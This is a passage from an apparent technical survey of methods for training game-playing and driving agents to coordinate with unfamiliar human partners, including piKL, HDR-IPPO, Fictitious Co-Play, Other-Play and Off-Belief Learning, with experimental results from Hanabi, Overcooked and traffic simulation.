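1. They improved the human model. Copies of the clone played 250,000 games while using search, with λ values centred on 1, 2, 5 and 10 and the original clone as the anchor. A new network learned from these games and took the approximate λ as an input, so it could imitate players of different strengths. Its average score with its own copies ranged from 21.81 at λ = 10 to 22.66 at λ = 1.
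2. They trained a best response to this model by reinforcement learning. The agent chose the action with the highest Q(a) + λ log π_h(a), where λ was 0.1. An action that people choose a hundredth as often as another therefore had to be worth about half a point more.
3. They added a search during play, with λ = 2 and the best response as the anchor. It mostly leaves the agent's choices alone but can prevent serious blunders when a person does something unfamiliar.

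The comparison agent was a best response to the first clone, without any penalty or search. It averaged 23.19 points with that clone, which is high for such a weak partner. Hu and colleagues took this as a sign that the agent had learned to rely on the clone's flaws.

In the first experiment, 56 testers each played with an expert human, with the ordinary best response and with piKL3, in random order and without knowing which partner they had. The experts had all played for more than 500 hours.

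| Testers | With a human expert | With the ordinary best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate players (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

The first row also includes two newcomers. Its standard errors are 1.3 to 1.5 points, so the difference between the two agents could easily be chance. Even piKL3's 2.6-point advantage over human experts is about 1.4 standard errors if the two sets of scores are treated as independent. Human data helps most when it comes from the people the agent will play with. Expert testers did far better with other experts than with either agent, probably because they shared well-known conventions that are less common in the games from Board Game Arena.

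In the second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games and knew which one they were playing with. They averaged 22.23 points with piKL3 and 21.21 with the ordinary best response (p = 0.097). They achieved perfect scores in 32% of games with piKL3 and 23% with the other agent (p = 0.058). These results suggest a modest improvement. Because the two agents differed in all three steps, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the KL penalty from the effects of the better human model and the extra search.

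### Driving

The penalty can also go directly into the loss that a network minimises during self-play. Dizdarević and colleagues, who used this method to build their human proxies for Hanabi, call it human-data-regularised independent proximal policy optimisation, or HDR-IPPO. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and "independent" means that each player learns from its own observations. The loss is

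L(π) = (1 − λ) × L_IPPO(π) + λ × KL(π_h ‖ π),

where L_IPPO is the ordinary self-play loss and λ lies between 0 and 1.

HDR-IPPO's divergence runs in the opposite direction from piKL's. It averages log(π_h(a) / π(a)) over the actions people take, so it becomes large when the agent almost never does something that people often do, while piKL's penalty becomes large when the agent often does something that people almost never do. Jacob and colleagues found that the exact form of the penalty mattered less than having a reasonable one. In any given situation, minimising HDR-IPPO's divergence is equivalent to maximising the likelihood of human actions, as OSP does. But OSP applies its term only to recorded situations, whereas HDR-IPPO can use the clone's probabilities in every situation the agent reaches.

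Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, applied the same loss to simulated traffic. They cloned human driving from 200 recorded nine-second scenes, only 30 minutes in total. One policy then controlled every vehicle in these scenes. A vehicle received 1 point for reaching its recorded driver's final position, and it was removed from the scene if it crashed or drove off the road. The reward included no traffic rules or safe distances, so vehicles could learn such habits only from the human data or from the need to avoid crashing.

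With λ = 0.06, the anchored agent drove much more realistically than an agent trained by ordinary self-play. On the training scenes, its average distance from the recorded driver's position was 0.54, compared with 1.32 for ordinary self-play and 0.31 for the clone. Its average speed error was 1.82, compared with 5.07 for ordinary self-play. When it controlled every vehicle, it reached its goal in 93% of cases, the same as ordinary self-play.

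To test compatibility with people, Cornelisse and Vinitsky let the agent control one vehicle while all the others repeated their recorded movements. The table shows results on 10,000 scenes that the agents had not trained on.

| Agent | Goal reached, with copies | Collisions, with copies | Goal reached, with recorded drivers | Collisions, with recorded drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 49.2% | 14.1% | 44.0% | 14.4% |
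| Ordinary self-play | 85.7% | 8.9% | 67.4% | 27.3% |
| Anchored self-play | 86.7% | 6.4% | 76.3% | 14.7% |
| Anchored, trained with recorded drivers | 76.5% | 10.3% | 72.7% | 11.4% |

Agents trained by ordinary self-play collided three times as often among recorded drivers as among copies of themselves. The anchor roughly halved the collisions with recorded drivers without lowering performance among copies. It helped most where vehicles had to coordinate. On the training scenes, when an agent's path crossed at least one other vehicle's, the agent without an anchor collided in 40% to 65% of cases, while the anchored agent's collision rate was only about 5 to 8 percentage points higher than its rate with copies. A review of 50 scenes suggested that the anchored agent collided less because it drove more like the recorded drivers, which helped it anticipate them, and because it kept a greater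 distance from other vehicles.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky conclude that self-play works better than training directly with recorded drivers. Self-play did better at reaching the goal, but the agent in the last row had fewer collisions with those drivers (11.4% compared with 14.7%). Collision rate probably matters more for a vehicle on a real road.

Recorded drivers are also imperfect test partners because they can't react. A real driver might brake to avoid a crash that happens in the test, or might respond to an odd manoeuvre in a way that causes a new problem. All the collision rates are far too high for actual driving, but Cornelisse and Vinitsky intended their agents as more realistic traffic for simulators, where human-like behaviour is useful even if the agents still crash. They attributed about 35% of the anchored agent's failures to poor coordination, and most of the rest to sharp turns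 or errors in the data.

### Choosing the strength of the anchor

In piKL, λ has the same units as the score, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ. This is why the Diplomacy agents, whose scores lie between 0 and 1, used values between 0.0001 and 0.1 for most of the game, while the Hanabi agents used values between 0.1 and 10. In the HDR-IPPO loss, λ weights one term relative to another, so its value of 0.06 cannot be compared with either range.

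The best λ also depends on what the policy is for. A model of human play needs a fairly high λ, while an agent that has to cooperate with people can use a lower one. The best λ is also lower for stronger players. In chess, the best setting for predicting players rated 1900 kept the search less close to the clone than the best setting for players rated 1100.

A very high λ reproduces the clone, including its mistakes. In Cornelisse and Vinitsky's driving experiment, replaying the human actions took vehicles off the road more than 12% of the time, partly because of noise in the data. The anchored agents learned to ignore most of these errors and left the road in 2% to 4% of cases on the training scenes, but the rate rose as the penalty got stronger. When λ = 0, training is ordinary self-play. Dizdarević and colleagues found that training from a Hanabi clone with no penalty led to policies that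 were weak, incompatible with people, or both.

An intermediate λ doesn't guarantee that self-play will settle on the human convention. In the earlier game, two players score 10 if both use convention A, 8 if both use B and 0 otherwise. Suppose people use B 99% of the time. With λ = 1, two agents that start from human play will stay with B, because A rarely scores when the partner rarely uses it. But if they start with A, they will keep using it more than 99% of the time, because the 10 points outweigh the penalty. With λ = 3, they settle on B from either starting point. A designer who wants a weak penalty should therefore also start training from the clone, as Dizdarević and colleagues did.

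The anchor helps less when people are divided between conventions. If half use A and half use B, the penalty for settling entirely on either one is only λ × log 2, or about 0.7λ, and it is the same for both. Self-play will then probably settle on one convention and fail with the half of people who use the other.

Researchers usually try several values of λ and look for one that raises the score with little loss of human likeness. They often measure human likeness by how well the agent predicts recorded human actions, but this can miss a departure from a rare but important convention. A bridge agent that gave one uncommon reply a new meaning would lose almost no accuracy, but its human partner would misunderstand that reply every time. Tests with human partners are more informative, but they are too slow and expensive to repeat for every λ.

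The amount of human data needed ranges from half an hour of driving to 240,000 games of Hanabi, and Hu and colleagues regard this need for data as their method's main limitation. The formula only requires a probability for each action, so the anchor could also be a policy derived from a written description of the convention.

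## Training with many partners or in many environments

Cloned partners and KL anchors both require records of human play. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) argue in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* that an agent can learn to coordinate with people without such records if it trains with a varied enough set of artificial partners. The agent would be used to unfamiliar partners, and people would be one more kind. The designer tries to make the partner distribution D broad enough to include something close to human play, rather than making D as a whole resemble it.

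### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse and colleagues wanted an agent that could handle differences in both convention and skill. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has three steps:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play. They differ only in their random starting point, so they can settle on different conventions.
2. Save copies of each agent during training, known as checkpoints, and keep three: the untrained agent, the copy that scored closest to half the final score, and the finished agent. These represent a beginner, an average player and an expert, and they require no extra training.
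3. Freeze all 96 partners and train a new agent with them by reinforcement learning, drawing a partner at random for each game.

The new agent's network has a memory, so it can use a partner's first moves to work out how that partner plays.

The team tested the method in a version of Overcooked with tomatoes instead of onions. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game across the five usual layouts, with and without the two weaker checkpoints in the training pool.

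| Test partner | All three checkpoints | Finished partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| New self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

With only four self-play agents and their checkpoints in the pool, the new agent still delivered 8.4 soups with the human proxy. Four agents at three skill levels were therefore better training partners than 32 experts. Increasing the number of agents from 32 to 128 made almost no difference. In Overcooked, practice with weak partners seems to matter more than practice with many conventions. This fits Yang and colleagues' observation that people differ from self-play agents mainly in speed.

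In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a random sequence of agents. After every two games, they said which of their last two partners they preferred. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a population that had trained together, or an agent trained with a model cloned from human play (p < 0.001 for each). Participants clearly preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to the self-play agent (p < 0.001), but their preference for it over the clone-trained agent was only just significant (p = 0.047).

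The agents' behaviour helps to explain the scores. People stood still for much of the game, as untrained partners often do but ordinary self-play partners rarely do. Where there were two pots, people and the Fictitious Co-Play agent used both about equally, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

These results show that an agent trained without human data can work well with people, at least in Overcooked, but not that training with varied partners is better than training with good human data. The rival agent trained with a single clone, which had learned from only half of the five games recorded per layout and played poorly in two of the layouts. A stronger rival would have trained with clones of many different people. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining human-like partners with varied ones.

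### Partners who want something else

The finished agents in a Fictitious Co-Play pool all try to maximise the game's score, and the earlier checkpoints are just worse at it. People may have other preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a kitchen called *Distant Tomato*. It accepts soups of three onions or three tomatoes, but a mixture earns nothing. Tomato soup takes many more steps, so every partner in the pool learned to cook only onion soup. The agent trained with them had never played with a partner who preferred tomatoes. When such a partner started a tomato soup, the agent added onions and ruined it.

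Yu and colleagues' solution, hidden-utility self-play, gives training partners private rewards of the form

R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₘφₘ,

where each φ records an event, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and each w sets how much the partner likes or dislikes it. The method draws the weights at random, then trains a pair in which the partner maximises R and its teammate maximises the game's real score. After doing this many times, it keeps 18 partners whose event counts differ widely. It adds 18 partners that pursue the real score and trains the final agent with all 36. This agent maximises the real score and never sees its partners' private rewards.

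Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed human policy, some hidden reward makes that policy part of an equilibrium. This is a weak guarantee, because a reward that is always zero makes every policy equally good. Success in practice depends on whether random weights on a short list of events produce habits like those of real people.

In Distant Tomato, the researchers paired each agent with a simple program that kept putting tomatoes in the pot. The hidden-utility agent scored 278 points with it, while Fictitious Co-Play and two other methods scored between 16 and 23. This test favours hidden-utility training because the method generates preferences like the program's. However, the researchers made sure that no test program matched a training partner.

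The evidence from people is more useful. Sixty volunteers, divided among five layouts, first played freely with the agents and ranked them, and they clearly preferred the hidden-utility agent. When they then played for the highest score, that agent did about as well as the others in Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, and significantly better in Counter Circuit. In a kitchen with three pots, it averaged 383 points against 317 to 324 for the others, which mostly ignored the middle pot. According to Yu and colleagues' project page, it was also the only agent in Coordination Ring that made way for people.

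Preparing for unusual partners barely lowered scores with ordinary ones. When people in Distant Tomato chose onions, the hidden-utility agent scored 340 points and Fictitious Co-Play scored 344. The main drawbacks are the computation needed to train many partners and the knowledge of the game needed to choose the events. No partner in the pool will have a preference that the listed events can't express.

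### Other ways to create variety

Separate training runs often produce similar partners, so several methods reward partners for differing from one another. Trajectory diversity gives a population of agents a bonus when their games unfold differently. Maximum-entropy population-based training rewards a population for making its average policy less predictable.

Generative partner models create new partners from existing ones. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) introduces one such method, GAMMA. As *CooT* (2025) explains, one network compresses a partner's recorded play into a short code for its strategy, skill and style, and a second network reconstructs the partner's actions from the code. Sampling new codes produces partners that blend the originals. The recorded play can come from artificial agents or people, and a designer with some human data can steer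 the sampling towards human-like codes. In tests with people in Overcooked, GAMMA improved on earlier methods with either source of data.

Other methods search for partners that score well with their own copies but badly with one another. But a partner can score badly with others simply by refusing to cooperate. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one of the partner's actions loses a point whatever the agent does. A partner rewarded for making the agent fail always chooses that action, and the agent learns nothing from it.

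Lauffer and colleagues therefore require each partner's policy to be a best response to at least one policy that a teammate could play. In the example, this rules out the action that always loses a point. Each remaining action suits one of the agent's two choices, so the agent learns to make each choice with equal probability. This guarantees it an average of half a point with any partner that meets the requirement.

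To enforce the requirement in larger games, rational policy gradient gives each partner a temporary teammate, called a manipulator, that is not needed after training. The partner learns only to score well with its manipulator, while the manipulator plays in ways that lead the partner to learn behavior that works badly with the other agents. However, the requirement may exclude some real human habits. For example, one of Yu and colleagues' test programs keeps covering the counters with dishes, which is unlikely to be the best response to a competent teammate.

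*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* trains partners with a penalty for coming close to a randomly chosen state of the game, such as standing in a certain spot with an onion. Each partner then has to find another way to do the job. Blocking an essential state, such as picking up a plate, would make the partner useless, so the method estimates how much each block lowers the expected score and gradually makes the most harmful blocks less likely. The main agent trains with these partners and with copies of itself, and it receives no information about which states are blocked.

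State blocking has a large advantage in a game where four agents start in the middle of a grid and must each reach a different corner or edge goal, so there are 24 ways to assign the goals. Fictitious Co-Play agents scored 987 with their own copies but only 236 with agents from other runs, where three other methods based on varied partners scored 128 to 146. State blocking scored 982 with copies and 957 with agents from other runs. In an Overcooked study with 40 people, it also scored highest in all five layouts and had the fewest collisions per delivery.

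An agent trained with a varied pool of partners may still settle on one compromise that works tolerably with most of them, rather than adapting to each. To address this, Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, divide the agent into two parts. One observes the partner and selects a "skill". The other chooses individual actions and earns a bonus for making its actions under each skill differ from its average behaviour. They report better results than earlier methods with both artificial and human partners in Overcooked.

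### Varying the environment instead

Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that variety could also come from the environment. They had trained a separate agent for each kitchen, and they conjectured that a single agent trained on arbitrary layouts would need more general ways of coordinating, perhaps the same ones that people use. For example, an agent that always uses the top pot would fail in a kitchen without one, so it might learn to use whichever pot its partner isn't using. If the conjecture is right, ordinary self-play across many layouts might be enough to train an agent that coordinates well with people.

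Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tested the idea. Their agent maximises

E[Jₘ(π, π)], with the environment m drawn at random,

so its partner is always its own copy but the kitchen keeps changing. A generator takes the walls of one of the five standard layouts, places the pots, ingredients, plates and delivery points at random, and sometimes rotates the result. It can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens, all of them solvable. The researchers excluded the exact standard layouts from training so that they could use them as tests. The tests were still not entirely unfamiliar, because the agent had trained with the same walls.

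In simulation, when agents from separate training runs were paired, the cross-environment agents coordinated better on the standard layouts than agents trained specifically on those layouts. The comparison agents were trained by self-play, Fictitious Co-Play or Yan and colleagues' method, which mixes random actions into the partner's play. The difference was greatest in 100 newly generated kitchens, where agents trained by the last two methods scored zero.

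Eighty people then played with the agents, 40 in Counter Circuit and 40 in Coordination Ring. The cross-environment agent scored significantly more than Fictitious Co-Play (p < 0.001) but less than Yan and colleagues' agent, which had trained on the test layout. But people rated the cross-environment agents better, including on how well they adapted and how enjoyable they were to play with. Jha and colleagues noticed that these agents were good at getting out of the way, even when that lost them points, and they had the fewest collisions. They may also have scored less because they followed people's inefficient plans.

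Further training on a single layout improved coordination between runs on that layout but lowered scores in new kitchens. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* shows more clearly what a general agent gives up. Each cell of the table below lists the agent's average score with its own copies, then its average score with agents from other runs.

| Training method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
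|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play on the layout | 158 / 32 | 287 / 41 | 253 / 187 | 200 / 10 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 103 / 107 | 159 / 166 | 224 / 227 | 128 / 140 |
| Cross-environment | 82 / 52 | 203 / 175 | 221 / 219 | 112 / 81 |
| State blocking | 246 / 168 | 333 / 316 | 257 / 256 | 193 / 160 |

Compared with self-play on a single layout, cross-environment training lowered the team score by 13% to 48%. Fictitious Co-Play lowered it by a similar amount, so both methods improved compatibility but reduced team performance. State blocking caused almost no loss and raised the team score considerably in the first two layouts. Ordinary self-play had apparently settled on poor strategies there, and practice with unusual partners helped the agent find better ones.

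The size of these differences is uncertain. The state-blocking team tuned its method separately for each environment. It also trained Fictitious Co-Play for 30 million steps, while Strouse and colleagues trained each of their agents for a billion. In the table, Fictitious Co-Play does better between runs than cross-environment training in three of the four layouts, whereas Jha and colleagues found cross-environment training better on average. It is therefore still unclear how many training environments give the same benefit as a given number of partners.

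### Combining partners and environments

Jha and colleagues also tried combining the two kinds of variety by adding random actions to the partner's play in the changing kitchens. On the standard layouts, the average score between runs fell from 131 to 28. They attributed the drop to noisier training, which would probably require a larger network and more time.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) succeeded with a method called Cross-Environment Co-Play in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They first trained several self-play agents across generated kitchens, keeping early, middle and late checkpoints of each. They then trained a new agent with these frozen partners, again in changing kitchens. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the game from its memory and its own action. Since the next state depends on what the partner does, the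 agent had to learn how its partner behaved to predict it well. Without this extra task, agents from different training runs scored clearly lower when paired.

Varying the environment may not be enough to teach an agent to coordinate with new partners. In a simple foraging game, two agents earn a reward only if they stand on the same one of two goals. Moving the goals around prevents a convention based on a fixed location, but a rule such as "choose the goal further to the left" still works everywhere, and so does the rule of choosing the one further to the right. With new partners and new goal positions, the cross-environment agent scored about half as much as the agent trained with varied partners and varied environments.

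In Overcooked, 73 people each played on either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring with six types of agent. The combined method scored significantly higher than the other five, which included Fictitious Co-Play and cross-environment training, and people rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. The study didn't test state blocking or Yan and colleagues' agent, which had outscored the cross-environment agent in Jha and colleagues' study. It therefore doesn't show whether the combined method beats the best specialists on their own layout.

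The agent did learn to judge its partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, it held an onion while one pot needed one more onion and a nearer pot needed two. With a skilled partner, it usually put the onion in the nearer pot and relied on the partner to bring the last one. With an unskilled partner, it tended to fill the farther pot itself, so that at least one soup would start cooking. Its estimates of people's skill also loosely matched the experience they reported having with the game.

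### Whether the pool covers the right partners

A designer who trains without human data has no direct way to check that the artificial partners include anyone like the agent's future users. One substitute is to measure how much the partners differ from one another. For a pool of N policies, Zhang and colleagues calculated

H(π̄) − (1/N) Σ H(πⱼ),

averaged over many game states. Here π̄ is the pool's average policy and H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a policy's actions are. The result is zero if all the partners act alike, and high if each is predictable but they do different things.

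Across the five standard layouts, the combined method's pool scored 0.30 for variety, slightly below Fictitious Co-Play's 0.31. CoMeDi, a method that searches for incompatible partners, produced the most varied pool, at 0.43, but its agent scored lower with people than the combined method's agent did. The agents differed in other ways too, so this doesn't show that variety is unhelpful, but the measure is a poor guide to success with people. It compares the partners only with one another, so a pool could score highly even if none of its partners played like a person.

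Whether partners require different responses is more relevant than whether they move differently, since two that move differently may need exactly the same help. *ZSC-Eval* (2023), a toolkit for testing coordination with strangers, generates partners with various preferences and selects those whose best responses differ most. It then measures how close an agent comes to the best response to each. This is a harder test than pairing agents from separate runs of one method, but the partners are still artificial.

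Human proxies don't solve the problem either, since the clones Yu and colleagues examined covered only a small part of human play. Zhang and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence. Their agent predicted people's movements more accurately than chance without having trained on any human games. Its predictions were better for people who scored more. Weaker players may be harder to predict, or the pool may represent them less well.

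A training pool can include the right partners in the wrong proportions. In the earlier game where convention A is worth 10 points and convention B is worth 8, most self-play runs would probably find A. Suppose 90% of the pool uses A, but all the people the agent later meets use B. An agent that can't tell its partners apart will always play A and score nothing with people, even though some of its training partners used B.

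The claim that variety is enough is most convincing when people's habits fall into a few broad types, such as slow or fast, clockwise or anticlockwise, onions or tomatoes. The claim is much weaker when partners rely on an arbitrary code. Lerer and Peysakhovich's signalling game had at least 6,840 ways to name three landmarks, and a pool of 32 speakers would cover less than 0.5% of them. An agent with a memory might learn an unfamiliar code during play, but only by making enough mistakes to work out what each symbol means. Hanabi allows few such mistakes, and Fictitious Co-Play has done poorly in that game.

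## Training that rules out arbitrary conventions

A pool of partners can't cover thousands of possible codes, but an agent may not need to know any of them if it and its partner both avoid arbitrary codes. Such an agent would use only what a sensible stranger could work out from the rules of the game, and expect its partner to do the same. It would then not need records of human play or a model of any particular player.

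### The lever game

Hu and colleagues, who proposed zero-shot coordination, illustrate it with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever without communicating. They score only if they pull the same lever, which earns 1 point for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. The levers have no numbers or colours, so they differ only in the points they earn.

Two players score only if they choose the same lever. Agents trained together by self-play settle on one of the nine levers worth 1 point, so they score 1 with their own copies. Agents from separate training runs choose the same lever only a ninth of the time and average about 0.11. Choosing the tenth lever scores 0.9 with any partner who reasons that it is the only one a stranger could single out. Self-play agents never choose it, because they can agree on a lever worth 1 during training.

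Training with a large pool of self-play partners wouldn't help. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* points out that every partner in the pool would pull one of the nine levers, so an agent trained with them would do the same. The tenth lever is the right choice only if the partner has also trained to coordinate with strangers.

### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, replaces the self-play objective J(π, π) with

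E[J(π, φ(π))], with φ drawn at random from the symmetries of the game.

A symmetry φ relabels the game's states, observations and actions without changing its rules or rewards, and φ(π) is the policy π with its labels changed to match. In the lever game, the symmetries shuffle the nine equal levers. A policy that always pulls one of these nine is therefore paired with a partner equally likely to pull any of them, and scores 1/9 on average. No symmetry moves the tenth lever, so a policy that always pulls it scores 0.9.

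A designer can add Other-Play to any self-play algorithm by giving each player a differently labelled version of every training game. In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable, so the designer can relabel them in 120 ways. When one player hints "red", the other may hear "blue" and see the cards and stacks recoloured to match. The listener can still learn from the hint which stack the card belongs to. But the players can't agree that red means "play your newest card", because the listener doesn't know which colour the speaker named.

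Hu and colleagues also argue that if one designer uses Other-Play, another designer can't do better than to use it too. They trained twelve agents with each of four methods, all based on the Simplified Action Decoder. In two of the methods, the agent also learned to predict whether each of its cards was playable, safe to discard or neither.

| Training method | With own copies | With the other agents |
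|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play made agents far more compatible and barely lowered their team score. The prediction task alone helped slightly more, probably because it encourages agents to act on facts about the cards. The twelve agents in each group spanned four network designs, which may be why the first cross-play score is so much lower than the 14.12 that Yu and colleagues measured for the same base method.

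The researchers then recruited 20 people from a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, averaging 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, with standard errors of about 1.2. Two different people played each deck, one with each agent, and Other-Play did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three (p = 0.004). If a team lost its last life, the averages still count the cards it had played before then. This happened in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent.

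The difference is large for such a small test, but Other-Play may not account for all of it, because the self-play agent came from an earlier project with a somewhat different training setup.

Other-Play requires the designer to know the game's symmetries, and it removes only conventions that treat interchangeable things differently. One agent trained with Other-Play used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". This convention treats all colours alike, so the random relabelling doesn't remove it, but a new partner would have no way to guess it.

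### Off-Belief Learning

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) went further in *Off-Belief Learning* and tried to remove all arbitrary meanings. In self-play, an action's meaning and the policy behind it depend on each other, so any shared code can sustain itself.

Off-Belief Learning breaks the circle by fixing the meaning of past actions. It starts from a known policy, π₀, and learns a new policy, π₁. At every turn, the agent interprets everything that has happened as if π₀ had chosen the actions, but assumes that everyone will follow π₁ from then on. Let Q(a) be the expected score after action a under these two assumptions. The new policy is

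π₁(a) ∝ exp(Q(a) / T),

where T is a small temperature.

Hu and colleagues proved that each π₀ leads to exactly one π₁. On the last turn, the value of each action depends only on the hidden cards, and π₀ determines how likely each set of cards is. This settles the policy for the last turn, which settles it for the turn before, and so on back to the start. Separate training runs should therefore reach the same policy, apart from errors in learning.

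The usual choice for π₀ is a player that acts at random. A random player chooses its hints for no reason, so they reveal only their literal content. Since the agent still expects competent play in future, it benefits from telling its partner useful facts.

For example, in one small game, Alice sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog. She can turn on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet too, or end the game and score 1 point. Otherwise, Bob can guess the pet, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or take half a point instead. Agents trained by self-play use the light as a code, but it means "cat" in half of the runs and "dog" in the other half, so pairs from different runs score 10 if their codes match and −10 if they don't. An agent trained by Off-Belief Learning learns that a stranger can't tell from the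 light which pet it is. Alice therefore removes the barrier, Bob guesses correctly, and they score 5 with partners from any run.

Suppose that in a game of Hanabi no stack has been started, you can see no green cards, and your partner tells you that your second card is green. Three of the ten green cards are 1s, so yours has a 30% chance of being a playable 1.

- At level 1, you read the hint as if a random player had given it. The probability stays at 30%, so you would normally wait for a hint about the card's rank.
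- At level 2, π₀ is the level 1 policy, so you assume that your partner shares facts because they are useful. Suppose a level 1 partner would give this hint 60% of the time if the card were a 1 and 15% of the time otherwise. The probability that it is a 1 rises to (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.15), or about 63%.

Repeating the process gives levels 3, 4 and so on. The hint gradually acquires a meaning beyond its literal content, based on what it would be useful to say rather than on an accident of training.

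The level 1 agent averaged 20.92 points with its copies and 20.85 with agents from other runs. It could identify both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards it played, and in most other cases it could identify the rank and any colour would have been playable. The agent's score is a good estimate of how well a pair can do in two-player Hanabi without any conventions. Ordinary self-play with the same training system averaged 24.27, so conventions added about 3.4 points. By level 4, Off-Belief Learning had recovered nearly all of that difference, averaging 24.10 points when agents played with their copies and 23.76 when they played with agents from other runs.

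Even when every training run produces the same convention, an unfamiliar partner may not expect it. Hu and colleagues paired their agents with two partners that had different but reasonable styles of play. One used colour hints to prompt a partner to play a card, and the other used rank hints. Between levels 2 and 4, the agents moved towards the first style and away from the second. Their score with the colour-hinting partner rose from 18.74 to 21.78, while their score with the rank-hinting partner fell from 15.99 to 14.46.

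The proof also requires players to take turns. If they act simultaneously, the designer has to put their moves in some order and hide the first player's move from the second. Off-Belief Learning therefore fails in the lever game, which motivated Other-Play. The second player would assume that the first had pulled a lever at random, so each of the nine equal levers would be worth 0.1 and the tenth only 0.09. The agent would then choose among the nine and score 1/9 on average with a stranger.

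### K-level reasoning

Behavioural game theory has a similar hierarchy called k-level reasoning. A level 0 player acts at random, and a player at each higher level best responds to the level below. Unlike an Off-Belief Learning agent, this player assumes that its partner will also play at the lower level in future. In the pet game, a level 1 Alice ends the game for 1 point, because a random Bob might guess wrong even after seeing the pet.

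In their work on Other-Play, Hu and colleagues trained ten levels of Hanabi agents one after another, but the cross-play score fluctuated from level to level and never exceeded 7 points. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) got much better results in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* by training five levels at the same time. Each level practised with the latest version of the level below, and training the whole hierarchy took 24 hours instead of 24 hours per level. The researchers also trained a best response to all five levels, with most weight on the top two.

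| Method | With own copies | With agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 |
| K-level, one level after another | 16.97 | 17.17 |
| K-level, all levels together | 22.29 | 22.14 |
| Best response to all levels | 23.40 | 23.29 |

When the levels trained in sequence, each one could adapt to the exact habits of a finished partner. The level 5 agent scored 22.77 with the level 4 agent it had trained with, but 17.04 with level 4 agents from other runs. It lost all its lives in about 20% of games with those agents, compared with 0.4% with its own partner. When the levels trained simultaneously, the score fell only from 23.47 to 23.16.

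Cui and colleagues explain that a partner that is still learning plays almost randomly at first and keeps changing. An agent training with it therefore sees more situations and can't attach precise meanings to the partner's actions, so it relies more on literal facts. In support, they found that a network guessed hidden cards less accurately from the play of several successive versions of a level 1 agent than from the play of the final version alone.

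K-level reasoning also has the practical advantage of not requiring the designer to know the game's symmetries, as Other-Play does, or to restart the game from imagined hands, as Off-Belief Learning does.

### Ties between equally good solutions

The argument that Other-Play is the best method for coordinating with strangers relies on the Other-Play objective having only one best policy. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* shows that this assumption can fail in a game with two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players gain 1 point if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. After the first round, each player sees which lever the other pulled.

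Since the levers are identical, both players must choose at random in the first round, and they match half the time. After a match, they can coordinate in the second round by both repeating their choice or both switching. After a mismatch, they choose at random again. Both policies average half a point over the two rounds, so Other-Play favors neither. But if one agent has learned to repeat and the other to switch, every match in the first round leads to a mismatch in the second, and the pair averages −0.5. In experiments, separate runs of Other-Play learned the two policies about equally often. The same problem may have contributed to the 8-point gap in Hanabi between playing with copies and playing with strangers when Other-Play was used without the prediction task.

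The paper's remedy is for designers to agree on how to rank the tied policies. Each designer trains up to 32 policies, scores them with a neural network whose random weights all the designers have agreed on, and keeps the policy with the highest score. This method nearly eliminated the failures in the experiments, and the paper proves that an exact version of it is optimal when designers can agree on an algorithm but not on labels.

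This solution defeats its own purpose, as the paper acknowledges, because agreeing on a network's random weights is as arbitrary as agreeing to drive on the left. A natural preference for simple policies might favour repeating over switching, but such a preference isn't always available. In a second game, one player has an extra task in the last round, which makes the players distinguishable. The best policies under Other-Play use this difference to decide which player moves to another lever after a mismatch. Nothing suggests which player should move, so a sensible pair of strangers would probably choose at random again. No tie-breaking rule can select the policy of choosing at random, because it scores lower than the arbitrary policies.

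The paper therefore proposes a stricter version of the problem, in which designers may share general ideas but not code, settings or random seeds. It does not define the boundary between a general idea and an implementation detail.

### Symmetries the agent finds for itself

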